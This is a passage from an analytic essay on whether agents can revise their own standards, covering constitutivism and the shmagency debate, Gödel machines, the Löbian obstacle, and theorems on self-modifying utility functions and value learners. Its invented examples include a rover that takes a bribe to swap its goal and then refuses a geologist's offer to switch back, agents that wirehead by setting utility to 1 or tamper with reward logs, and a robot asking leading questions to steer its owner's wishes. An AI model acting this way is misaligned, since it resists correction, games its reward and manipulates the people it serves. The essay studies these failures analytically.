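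The indeterminacy may still be limited. Almost no sensible method of idealising the student would have her choose courses by the length of their titles, and she can trust a conclusion that nearly every method supports. But the methods are most likely to disagree over close rivals such as interest and prestige, which is where she wanted help.

### Reasoning with the standards one has

These objections assume that the student could do better than reason from the standards she already has, and it is hard to see how. Whatever she uses to examine her standards will be something she already accepts. Even deferring to a wise friend or a computer program would be her own decision, made by her present standards. As Watson argued, she can't disown all her values at once. Every agent is in this position, like Neurath's sailors, who must rebuild their ship at sea.

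This reply need not permit every circle, because only some circles can expose a mistake. Suppose a letter contains the sentence "Everything in this letter is true" and then gives the winner of tomorrow's race. The first sentence supports the second, but it would have supported the name of any other horse equally well. The student's test of her memory against her old diaries is also partly circular, since she uses her memory to read the diaries and to recognise her handwriting. But the test could still go badly for her memory, because the diaries might record courses that she has no recollection of taking.

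People do find serious faults in their standards by using other standards they already hold. A woman brought up in a strict sect may leave it because the sect taught her to prize honesty and she catches the elders lying. She doesn't need to be neutral about everything to judge them.

This is a convincing answer to anyone who demands that a person justify her standards without any starting point. It is less help in choosing between the two end states. A bad method of forming beliefs tends to produce false predictions, whatever the person thinks of the method. A standard for choosing goals makes no predictions, so only the other things a person cares about can give her reason to question it. The careerist has forgotten her courses, but she has won her prizes, so nothing has gone wrong by her standards.

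### Aims that come with agency

The second answer avoids the contest between starting points by looking for an aim that everyone shares. *Constitutivism* is the view that some aim or standard is part of what it is to be an agent. In the usual comparison, someone who moves chess pieces without trying to follow the rules isn't playing chess, even badly. Similarly, constitutivists say that a creature without the relevant aim would not be acting in the full sense in which people act.

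David Velleman thought that only a motive that a person cannot stand back from could play the agent's part. He proposed the aim of self-understanding. People tend to do what makes sense to them, and they are uneasy when they can't tell what they are doing. A woman who walks into the kitchen and forgets why she came will usually stop until she remembers. For Christine Korsgaard, the aim is self-constitution, or making oneself into a unified agent. Silverstein, in *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*, quotes her claim that we "constitute ourselves as agents" by choosing our actions according to principles of practical reason, "especially moral principles".

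Silverstein argues that people can go on deliberating after they have settled what they have most reason to do, so deliberation must be directed at some further question. On his account, the constitutive aim determines that question. For Jeremy Bentham, who thought that pleasure and pain govern everything people do, the question would be which option is the most pleasant or the least painful. On the more familiar view associated with Hobbes and Hume, it would be how to achieve one's ultimate goals.

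If some aim like this exists, the regress of revision ends because Openness is false. The student could revise everything else about herself, but any guided revision of the aim would be an act of hers and so would already be motivated by that aim. She would have an unalterable standard that nobody chose. Unlike a rule in read-only memory, it would not be locked in place. She could take a drug that destroyed the aim, but she would then stop being an agent, and no agent with a new aim would replace her.

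### Why be an agent?

Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, made the best-known objection. The rules of chess bind only people who have a reason to play, and nothing in the rules supplies that reason. *New Shmagency Worries* makes the point with a rival game, "shmess", since the rules of chess don't help someone decide which of the two to play. Enoch imagines a *shmagent*, a creature very like an agent but without the constitutive aim. When the shmagent is told that it can't act without aiming at self-constitution, it replies that it is happy not acting and asks why it should be an agent.

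A constitutivist might look for a wider activity that includes both agents and shmagents. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, calls this activity "uberagency" and points out that someone could still ask why she should be an uberagent. The same question would arise at every higher level, so Enoch's objection could lead to a separate regress for constitutivism.

Ferrero thinks the regress never starts, because agency is unlike chess. His argument runs roughly as follows.

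1. To ask whether one should accept a standard is to look for reasons for acting.
2. Looking for reasons for acting, and responding to them, is an exercise of agency.
3. Anyone exercising her agency is already guided by its constitutive aim.
4. So nobody can ask for a reason to accept the aim from a position outside it.

A chess player who stops to wonder whether chess is worth her time is no longer playing chess, but she is still an agent. Ferrero says that agency has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, because doing anything else on purpose is also exercising agency. It is also closed, in the sense that reflecting on whether to be an agent is itself an exercise of agency. He accepts that people can stop being agents, by falling asleep or by killing themselves. But a person considering suicide is trying to find out whether she has good enough reason for it, so she defers to the standards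 of agency until the end. There may also be creatures with no interest in those standards, but Ferrero doesn't see their existence as an objection. If one of them happened to produce the sounds of the shmagent's speech, it would challenge his view no more than a parrot reciting the speech would.

Enoch had anticipated part of this. Even if nobody can opt out of agency, he wrote, a person could take part half-heartedly and under protest, without accepting its aims as her own. Ferrero replies that people can be half-hearted about chess because they can play for some other aim. A man forced to play at gunpoint, for example, moves the pieces correctly to stay alive. But someone who tries to merely go through the motions of agency is also pursuing an aim, so she is an agent in earnest.

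Enoch (2011) returned to the dispute in *Shmagency revisited*, where, according to *The shmagency question*, he denies that Ferrero's point about closure helps. His reply, in outline, is that the questioner need not be a shmagent, because an ordinary agent can ask whether she has any reason to care about an aim she can't help having. She may be pursuing the aim even as she asks, but that doesn't show that it is worth pursuing. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* makes a similar point about desires. Someone's most urgent desire might be to spend his evenings howling at the moon, but having that desire doesn't show that it isn't arbitrary. It would presumably be no less arbitrary if everyone had it and nobody could get rid of it.

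Ferrero would resist the comparison, because a man can step back from his urge to howl and judge it by his other concerns, while nobody can step back from agency as a whole. He also accepts that agency isn't justified just because it is inescapable. When an agent asks whether she has reason to be one, the standards of agency determine what counts as a correct answer, and the answer could in principle be no. She would then be rationally required to stop responding to reasons at once, but any step she took to comply would itself be a response to a reason.

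Others think that constitutivists don't have to win this argument. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Similarly, a person may have good reasons to look after their health even if they had no reason to be born. *The shmagency question* also holds that philosophers have greatly overestimated the objection, because both sides have misunderstood where the authority of a constitutive norm comes from.

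The dispute matters less for the regress of revision than it first appears, because Enoch's challenge concerns justification. If every agent has a constitutive aim, that aim can guide her revisions whether or not she can answer the shmagent. There would also be a strong case for the aim's agential authority, since without it there would be no agent for any other attitude to represent.

Another difficulty is that some agents may not have the aim of self-understanding at all. The household robot ranks tasks, and we can imagine it comparing and replacing rules without any interest in understanding itself. Ferrero doubts that shmagents would behave much like agents except by accident, but an engineer could build the resemblance in. Ferrero could answer that such a robot shows at most that self-understanding is the wrong account of what agency requires, or that the robot isn't a full agent. But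 even if it isn't a full agent, it can still revise its criteria, so the regress argument applies to it, and an aim that only full agents have won't end its regress.

### Whether the aim can choose between revisions

Suppose the student does aim at self-understanding and has to decide between the scholar's standards and the careerist's. The aim gives her a reason to avoid the mixed sets, since it is hard to make sense of oneself while choosing courses for one reason and judging them by another. Constitutivism therefore explains why fit between standards should matter to an agent, which the coherentist's account does not. But the scholar and the careerist both make perfect sense to themselves, so the aim does not settle which standards she should adopt. Nor does the aim of self-constitution if it requires only unity, since both are unified.

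The aim may also favour whichever set is closer to what the student already does, because a small change is easier to understand than a large one. The starting point would then determine the choice, as it did before.

The aim of self-understanding doesn't even settle what counts as "making sense" of what one does. According to Ferrero, Velleman allows that some people understand what they do as part of a story, while others understand it through its psychological causes. Suppose the student has obeyed her father for ten years and is now choosing her last course. A break with him might make the best sense of those years as a story, but a psychological explanation would lead one to expect another prestigious course. Velleman accepts that the choice between the two kinds of understanding might be arbitrary. Ferrero agrees, and adds that this doesn't make agency itself optional.

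Korsgaard thinks the requirements of agency include moral principles. If she is right, these requirements would exclude many revisions, including some that would make a person more coherent. The aim that Velleman attributes to agency is less demanding, and Paakkunainen notes that a norm of self-understanding need not lead to a recognisably moral life. For example, a miser who knows exactly why he never spends money may understand himself better than most generous people do.

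An aim with more content would settle more of these choices. If the aim were pleasure, as Bentham held, the student could choose by comparing the pleasures of the two lives, provided she could measure them. But people seem able to act without aiming at pleasure, so it is a poor candidate for an aim that nobody can act without. The argument from inescapability is most convincing when agency means only the capacity to respond to reasons and discuss them. Ferrero deliberately defends the argument at that general level, and he concedes that so general a concept may have too little content to yield particular norms. He thinks fuller accounts, such as Velleman's and Korsgaard's, are more likely to yield them. A critic can then ask for proof that agency in the fuller sense is also inescapable. Each addition that would help the student choose makes it easier to imagine someone who deliberates well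 without it.

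## The Gödel machine: a utility function that can license its own replacement

An engineer can write an aim into her program and make it as specific as she likes, so she doesn't have to find one that every agent shares. But if the program can rewrite every part of itself, it can rewrite the aim too. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, revised until 2006) describes such a program. A *Gödel machine* rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful, as measured by its current utility function. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed formal statements that refer to themselves.

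### The parts of the machine

Suppose a Gödel machine controls a rover that collects rock samples on Mars. (The rover and all its figures are invented.) The rover's software starts with two main parts. The *problem solver* drives the rover and could be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The *proof searcher* looks for improvements to any part of the software, including itself.

The machine runs for a lifetime of T steps and receives a reward r at each step, which may be zero. Schmidhuber's standard utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect from now on:

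u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is everything in the machine's memory, Env is the state of the environment, t is the current step, and E is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. Designers can use other functions, such as one that counts only the worst case. Schmidhuber (2007) calls the function "user-defined", so the machine starts with a standard that somebody else chose.

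To prove anything about its future, the machine needs premises. Its designers supply them as axioms, which they store in the software.

| Axioms about | In the rover |
|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the memory |
| Rewards and costs | A stored sample adds 1, and driving uses up the battery |
| Environment | What kinds of terrain the rover may meet |
| Uncertainty | The ordinary rules of probability and arithmetic |
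| Initial state | The complete text of the rover's first program |
| Utility | The goal is the expected number of samples by the end of the mission |

Schmidhuber points out that some programs can print their own complete text. Such a program stores a template with a gap and fills the gap with the template itself, so it doesn't need to store an endless series of copies within copies.

The proof searcher tests small programs that write proofs. It gives each one a starting probability P, higher for shorter programs, and works in phases. In phase i it runs every program whose P is at least 1/2ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P steps. A program with a probability of 1/8 can therefore run for one step in phase 3, two in phase 4 and 128 in phase 10. Even unlikely programs run eventually, and no program can use up all the time. The programs can extend a proof only with an axiom, a consequence of earlier lines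 or an observation of the machine's own memory, so they can't add a false step.

### The target theorem

The searcher is looking for a pair, consisting of a new program and a proof that switching to it is worthwhile. The last line of the proof must be a *target theorem*, which has this form:

u[ s(t₁) with switch = 1, Env(t₁) ] > u[ s(t₁) with switch = 0, Env(t₁) ]

The switch is a single bit in memory. If it is 1, the new program takes control at time t₁, and if it is 0, the present software carries on. The time t₁ lies slightly in the future because checking a proof takes time. If the proof is valid and t₁ has not passed, the machine sets the bit to 1 and waits for t₁ to pass. The new program can then overwrite everything, including the proof searcher and the routine that checked the proof, except a few items that belong to the hardware, such as the clock and the incoming data.

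The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly, since it only needs to prove which is higher. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a change that takes negligible time can double the speed of part of the proof searcher. It may be easy to prove that this change is worth making without calculating how much reward it will bring.

The right-hand side of the inequality, the utility of keeping the present software, includes the value of all the improvements the machine would find later, because that software would continue searching for better programs. This is the basis of Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem*. Given consistent axioms and a utility function that can be written formally, every change the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. If waiting were better, the inequality would be false and the machine could not have proved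 it.

The argument requires axioms whose consequences about utility are true, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee this. The word "global" can also mislead, because the theorem compares a change only with what this searcher would otherwise have gone on to do.

The theorem doesn't imply that the machine will ever change, since a machine that never finds a proof satisfies it trivially. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some real improvements. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much about it either. This seems to overlook that people often adopt a method after trying it out. Schmidhuber's own earlier *success-story algorithm* worked similarly, undoing any change that had not been followed by faster gains in reward. According to *Self-Referential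 Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), builders of working systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have also replaced proofs with tests and statistical estimates.

### One level in place of many

A designer who lets a program improve itself may want a second program to judge the improvements, a third to judge the second, and so on. Schmidhuber holds that in a Gödel machine all these "meta-levels" collapse into one. A target theorem covers the machine's whole remaining life, so a proof that a change is better already accounts for every later change it affects.

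Suppose the rover considers replacing its proof searcher. A new searcher collects no rocks itself, so it is valuable only for the improvements it will find. The rover judges the searcher by the expected number of rock samples, just as it would judge a new way to grip a rock. The rover therefore needs no separate standard for searchers, or for ways of choosing them.

Lipman's agent also treats methods of choosing as further options, but its preferences stay fixed, whereas the Gödel machine can apply the same test to its utility function. In terms of the regress argument, the machine violates Order, because its current utility function guides the choice of its own replacement.

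### A rover that counts samples

Schmidhuber's list of possible self-improvements includes changing the machine's utility function and target theorem, but only if the new ones are "provably better according to the *old* ones". The rover's current utility function counts samples, and the rover can expect to collect 100 if it makes no change. The table shows three changes that somebody might offer it, as separate cases.

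| Change | Samples the rover can expect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | |
| Count drill holes instead of samples | 108 | Adopted |
| Prize scenic routes | 60 | Refused |
| Prize scenic routes and receive a bribe of 50 samples | 110 | Adopted |

Drill holes are a proxy for samples that takes less power to count, since the rover has to weigh and inspect each sample. The rover uses the saved power for drilling, and because most holes yield a sample, it ends up with 108 samples. After the change, though, its goal is to drill holes, so if it comes across soft sand where drilling is quick and yields nothing, it will drill there. The figure of 108 allows for that possibility, but if it happens, the rover won't go back to counting samples for their own sake.

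If the rover switched to a utility function that valued scenic routes, it would collect only 60 samples, so the switch fails under its current function, which counts samples. The views don't affect this result because the current function gives them no weight.

Then a film company offers to deliver 50 samples if the rover will value scenic routes for the rest of the mission. The total is now 60 + 50 = 110, which is more than 100, so the rover accepts. From then on, the rover judges every proposed change by the scenic function. If a geologist offers it 200 samples to change back, it will refuse, because it no longer values samples.

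The film company has to make sure that the change lasts, because the bribe works only if the rover can't take the samples and then change back. Suppose the rover could install the scenic function with a timer, collect the 50 samples and switch back to the sample-count function the next day. It would end up with nearly 150 samples. If the proof searcher would find this plan in time, waiting is worth nearly 150, and the rover can't prove that the lasting change is better than waiting.

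The rover therefore has to justify a change by its first utility function, but the change can replace that function. Such a replacement is a self-licensed change, like the household robot's switch to counting urgent requests. After several changes, the rover might have a function that it would have rejected at the start, when it judged changes by the sample count. The rover used the sample count to approve the first change, taking into account what was likely to follow, but the sample count doesn't determine later changes that depend on new information.

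The gate does keep out one kind of change that people worry about, a switch to what Schmidhuber calls a "bogus" utility function, which makes unfounded promises of huge rewards. For example, if the rover installed a function that returns a million whatever it does, it would have no reason to move and might collect nothing. The gate would therefore reject the change based on the sample count.

But the gate can't correct a utility function that was badly chosen at the start. Schmidhuber mentions "uninteresting" environments in which a machine gets the most reward by repeating one action that stimulates its pleasure centre. It may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, to repeat the action faster. After that, the machine can make no more guided revisions, although it could originally change any of its standards.

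Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed version of the target theorem, with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine makes any change that it can prove will do no harm. The rover could then adopt a new utility function that yielded exactly 100 samples. The change would be allowed but would score no higher under the old function, so the choice among such new functions would depend on which proof the searcher found first.

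### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

Most useful upgrades would leave the rover with a proof searcher of some kind. The upgraded rover will act on proofs that nobody has found yet, so the present rover can't approve the upgrade by working out everything the new one will do. The present rover needs a general reason to trust the new rover's proofs. Fallenstein and Soares describe the wider task in *Vingean Reflection* as reasoning reliably about future versions that may be far more intelligent than the present one.

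*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals. The paper calls this *tiling*, because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ran into a difficulty that researchers now call the *Löbian obstacle*, after the logician Martin Löb.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) explains the obstacle using a simple agent with a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that suggests alternatives. The agent takes a suggestion only if it comes with a proof, in some formal theory T, that the suggested action is at least as good as the default. If T proves only truths, the agent never does worse than its default.

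The agent should be able to use this argument to approve a successor with the same design. To do so, it has to prove in T that the successor's proofs can be relied on. If the successor uses a theory T′, the agent needs the following principle for every relevant statement φ:

If T′ proves φ, then φ is true.

Suppose the successor uses the same theory, so T′ is T, and let φ be "0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, the principle amounts to the claim that T never proves a contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory of this strength can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent.

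By Löb's theorem, a more general result, T can prove the principle for a particular φ only if it can already prove φ itself. The agent needs the principle for every statement of the form "this action is at least as good as the successor's default". T would therefore have to prove all of these statements, which together mean that the default is the worst possible policy. With ordinary axioms, such as those of standard set theory, the argument fails, and the agent can't approve even an obviously safe rewrite.

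The result is a regress in trust. We could add to T the axiom that whatever T proves is true, but this gives us a stronger theory, which can't prove its own soundness either. Each theory needs a stronger one to certify it, much as each standard seemed to need a higher one, so an agent that wants to keep its present strength can't certify the theory it reasons with.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. A Gödel machine can't prove that a successor's theory is consistent if it is the same as its own. It also has trouble with the right-hand side of the target theorem, the value of staying as it is, because staying means continuing to rely on its own axioms. If those axioms were inconsistent, the machine could prove anything, so it might approve any program, even the best one by luck. Because it can't rule this out, it can't prove that a given change is better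 than staying.

This suggests that a Gödel machine would make far fewer changes than Schmidhuber hoped, but it doesn't refute the global optimality theorem, which assumes consistency and concerns only the changes that a machine makes. Some simple changes may escape the objection. In one of his examples, the machine starts with a general method that needs a very long set-up phase, but pressing a lever repeatedly brings the most reward. A short proof shows that the machine should stop setting up and start pressing. If nothing could bring more reward than pressing the lever at once, continuing the set-up could not be better, even through a lucky accident.

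### A button that never gets pressed

Giving the agent the principle it needs as an axiom could go wrong, as Fallenstein and Soares show with the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed at some time and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same position at the next step.

The agent reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have proved that the button will get pressed even if it waits again. It trusts its own later proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and that there is no harm in waiting. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button.

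An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't complete this reasoning, because it can't prove that its later proofs are reliable, so it presses the button. The same weakness stops it from approving safe rewrites. A repair has to let the agent approve those rewrites without also letting it put off its task forever.

### Repairs that ration or restrict trust

One repair uses a sequence of theories. T₀ is ordinary set theory, T₁ adds the axiom that T₀'s theorems are true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor that uses T₆ is reliable, and that successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent has to accept a weaker theory with each rewrite.

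They consider a result by Fallenstein more promising. It shows that there is an endless sequence of theories, all of which prove only truths, in which each theory can show that the next one is reliable about a certain class of statements. These are statements that some condition holds for every future time t, where a computer can check the condition for any given t. An example of such a condition is "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Because the sequence is endless, an agent that moves along it can rewrite itself any number of times.

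Utility comparisons can also take this form if the agent discounts later rewards with weights that add up to a finite total. Rewards beyond a sufficiently distant date can then make only a tiny difference, so the agent can settle the comparison by looking at a finite stretch of time. The utilities and weights must also be computable.

This sequence has a first member, unlike the loans of sugar in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example. Trust in each later theory comes from the one before it, and trust in the first comes from whoever chose it. The repair lets an agent pass trust on to its successors indefinitely, but the agent can't generate that trust by itself. Fallenstein and Soares left a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

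### Agents that reason with probabilities

Löb's theorem applies to proofs, but most decisions rest on probabilities. Schmidhuber thought that a probabilistic version of his machine might be the most realistic, since all physical hardware makes errors. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from Stuart Armstrong's observation that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It defines trust by preference, so that an agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify that self when given the chance.

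Demski and colleagues apply this definition to *updateless decision theory*, which tells an agent to do what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it knew which situation it would be in. One version chooses a response to every possible situation in a single calculation. They assume that results depend only on what the agent effectively does, whether or not it modifies itself to do it, so an agent using this version never strictly prefers to modify itself. They don't find this result very satisfying, because the single calculation settles everything and leaves no separate later decision to trust.

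Another version of the theory decides about each situation separately, which is closer to how a real agent would have to work, but an agent using it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then has its memory of the choice erased and must choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, its expected payoff is 10q dollars for green and 5(1 − q) dollars for red. It will therefore press red whenever q is below one third, even though pressing green both times would pay more.

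An agent like this has good reason to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues prove that it won't want to, assuming no such failures can occur, but they concede that its self-trust then rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption". They then look for weaker assumptions, and describe all their results as preliminary sketches.

A system by Paul Christiano and colleagues used probabilities to get around the Löbian obstacle, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it was subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

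### A utility function stored as read-only data

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the Gödel machine in 2026 from a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version of itself. When they use a proof checker as the evaluator and a proof searcher as the modifier, the program makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem and the collapse of the meta-levels carry over. The Löbian obstacle presumably does too, although they avoid it in their more general design by requiring only approximate trust over a limited period.

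A self-modifying program can also replace the part of itself that does the replacing. It first stores the new part as inactive data, then transfers control to it, and only then overwrites the old part.

Zhang and colleagues' version receives the axioms and the utility function as read-only data, but they add that the program can rewrite the region that holds the text of the axioms, so only its own evaluations protect that text. Their version is therefore closer than it seems to Schmidhuber's machine, which could replace its utility function if the old one justified the change. The program cannot rewrite the stream of rewards that arrives from outside. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a program of this kind can rewrite any region of its code, including the evaluator. A safety rule inside the program is therefore never guaranteed to last, and an unconditional guarantee has to come from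 a barrier outside it.

Suppose the engineers put the rover's sample count in memory that no instruction can overwrite, and the film company makes its offer again. The rover can still prove that it would get 110 samples by switching to a program that drives along scenic routes and never reads the locked memory. After the switch, the sample count would remain unchanged in memory but have no effect on what the rover did.

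## Which utility function judges a change of utility function

The Gödel machine tests each rewrite by its current utility function, so the rover judged the film company's bribe by counting samples, even though it was about to adopt a utility function that ignored them. Schmidhuber could instead have designed the machine to judge a rewrite by the utility function it will have afterwards. The rover would then have scored the rest of the mission by its scenery.

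The rover's utility function, the sample count, assigns a number to every possible mission, but it doesn't determine whether the rover should still go by those numbers once it has a different function. The rover also needs a *scoring rule*, which specifies whether its present or its future utility function scores later events. Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) that agents with the same utility function can behave in opposite ways because their scoring rules differ.

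### Three agents with the same utility function

In Everitt and colleagues' model, an agent chooses at each step t both how to act on the world and which utility function uₜ₊₁ it will have at the next step. It can choose any function, including the one it already has. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1.

The agent values an action by adding the score of what happens next to the discounted value of everything after that. The three agents do this differently:

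- Hedonistic: Q(aₜ) = E[ uₜ₊₁(h) + γ × V(h, π) ]
- Ignorant: Q(aₜ) = E[ uₜ(h) + γ × Vₜ(h, π) ]
- Realistic: Q(aₜ) = E[ uₜ(h) + γ × Vₜ(h, πₜ₊₁) ]

Here h is the history up to the agent's next observation, and E is the average over possible observations. V is the value of the remaining future, computed by the same rule, and the subscript in Vₜ means that all of it is scored with uₜ. A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation. The agent follows π now and will follow πₜ₊₁ after the change.

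The *hedonistic agent* scores each event by the utility function it will have when the event happens. The *ignorant agent* and the *realistic agent* both score every event by their present utility function. The ignorant agent predicts that it will keep acting as it does now even if it changes its own program, while the realistic agent foresees that a new utility function will change how it acts. According to Everitt and colleagues, designers typically produce an ignorant agent when they assume that its actions affect only the outside world.

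### Two nights of requests

Suppose the household robot's utility each night is the share of requests it meets, which is 0.8 if it works and 0 if it stays on its charger. There are two nights, which count equally. On the first night only, the robot can also replace this utility function with one that always returns 1. The robot stays on its charger whenever it gains nothing by working.

| Agent | Value of keeping the count | Value of switching | Choice | Actual total by the request count |
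|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches | 0 |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either | 1.6 or 0.8 |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keeps | 1.6 |

The hedonistic robot does no work on either night, because it already uses the new function to score the first night. The ignorant robot expects to work on the second night whether or not it switches, so it sees no difference between the options. If it happens to switch, it works on the first night but spends the second on its charger, contrary to its forecast. The realistic robot foresees that idle night and counts it as a loss.

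Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that sets its utility function to "return 1". A hedonistic agent would enter the command, while a realistic one would see that its future self would then play worse chess.

Better foresight doesn't solve the hedonistic robot's problem. Even if it correctly predicts that it will sit on its charger, it still gives that future a score of 2. Everitt and colleagues note that their result about hedonistic agents also holds for agents with such foresight. Predicting the effects of a change is therefore separate from deciding which function should score them, and the realistic agent has to do both correctly.

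### What the theorems assume

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. They assume that the agent knows how its actions will modify it, and that neither the utility functions nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on modifications as such. An agent therefore can't gain or lose utility just by having modified itself, and the world can't respond to what is in the agent's files.

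The hedonistic agent's optimal choice is always to install the function that returns 1. This gives a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent could get. With γ = 0.9, the total is 10.

The ignorant agent assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in one self-modification, if the policies it can adopt also ignore past modifications. It might therefore adopt a disastrous policy by accident.

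The theorem about the realistic agent applies when the agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic rule. Whatever the agent then observes and however it rewrites itself, each later policy will choose actions that are as good by its first utility function, u₁, as those the first policy would have chosen. The proof goes step by step. If a possible successor would do worse by u₁ after some observation, it has a lower expected value than one without that flaw, because the agent gives every possible observation some probability. An agent that is still choosing optimally therefore won't pick it. Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by u₁, because the realistic rule calculates expected u₁.

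The realistic agent can change its utility function without contradicting the theorem. The robot could adopt a function that halves every score, for example, because it would then act exactly as before. The theorem also doesn't rule out the robot tampering with the log of requests that the function reads. It covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a later policy may include terrible plans for situations that never arise.

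The Gödel machine's rover scores by its present function and still gave up counting samples. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that the world doesn't respond to which utility function an agent has. The film company broke that assumption by paying the rover for having a particular function. The switch to counting drill holes also broke it, because it saved power. A realistic agent would accept both changes, as the rover did.

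The realistic agent must also optimise perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. Discounting makes a distant loss look small, so such an agent may accept a modification that will be very costly later. By the original utility function, the loss in future value from step t onwards can, in the worst case, be roughly

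min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ) )

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this loss is 0.01 at the first step and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it reaches 10, which is everything the agent could have achieved. By contrast, an agent that optimises perfectly but has a slightly inaccurate utility function loses at most about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, no matter how long it runs. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect optimiser will do this badly, but their result means that the realistic rule reliably protects the first utility function only in an agent that applies the rule without error.

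### A robot that learns what to value

*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) defines *value learners*, agents that can learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Such an agent holds a probability distribution over utility functions. In a later version, from *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a chess agent may not know at first which positions have high utility, and it updates its distribution as it plays.

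For each action a, a value learner calculates

value(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) × Σᵤ P(u | h) × u(h)

For each history h that might follow an action, the agent works out how probable each utility function u would be given h. It then scores h by averaging the values the functions assign to it, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose the household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The right drink has utility 1, the wrong one has utility 0, and the delay from asking first subtracts 0.1. If the robot guesses, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks, it will know which drink to make, so its expected utility is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The robot therefore asks, because asking has the higher expected utility.

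If the robot scored the future by its present mixture of utility functions, either drink would be worth 0.5 whatever the owner said. Asking would then be worth only 0.4, so the robot would guess. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent whose initial utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

A value learner therefore scores the future by what it will believe then, which makes it look like the hedonistic agent. *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why it need not convince itself that everything is worth 1. The post treats an update to the utility function as an abstract process, not a physical one, because the probability distribution specifies which actions and observations can change the function. If the robot overwrites its memory with "everything is worth 1", it only produces another history,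 and it gains nothing unless P(u | h) treats overwriting as evidence about the owner's wishes.

A badly chosen P(u | h) gives the robot another way to cheat. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that an agent that updates its values may have a motive to influence which values it ends up with. Suppose the robot makes tea perfectly, but its coffee is drinkable only six times in ten. It can ask a neutral question or "Tea, as usual?" Owners who want tea will say yes to the second question, and so will four in five owners who want coffee, out of politeness.

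| Question | Value if the robot takes every answer at face value | Value if it allows for politeness |
|---|---|---|
| "Tea or coffee?" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "Tea, as usual?" | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.86 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.46 |

If the robot takes answers at face value, it prefers the leading question, which makes its owner's wishes easier to satisfy. If it allows for politeness, it realises that many of those who say yes want coffee, so it prefers the neutral question. The two cases differ only in the robot's updating rule. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that has no motive to influence the selection. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, treats motivated value selection as one case of a wider problem, an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and the definition that produces it.

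A value learner changes what it pursues in response to evidence, but its initial distribution over utility functions and its updating rule still govern those changes. Evidence can move the robot from tea to coffee, but it can't introduce a utility function whose initial probability was zero. It also can't change what the robot counts as evidence, unless the designer wrote the rule to allow this.

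### Goals that accept updates

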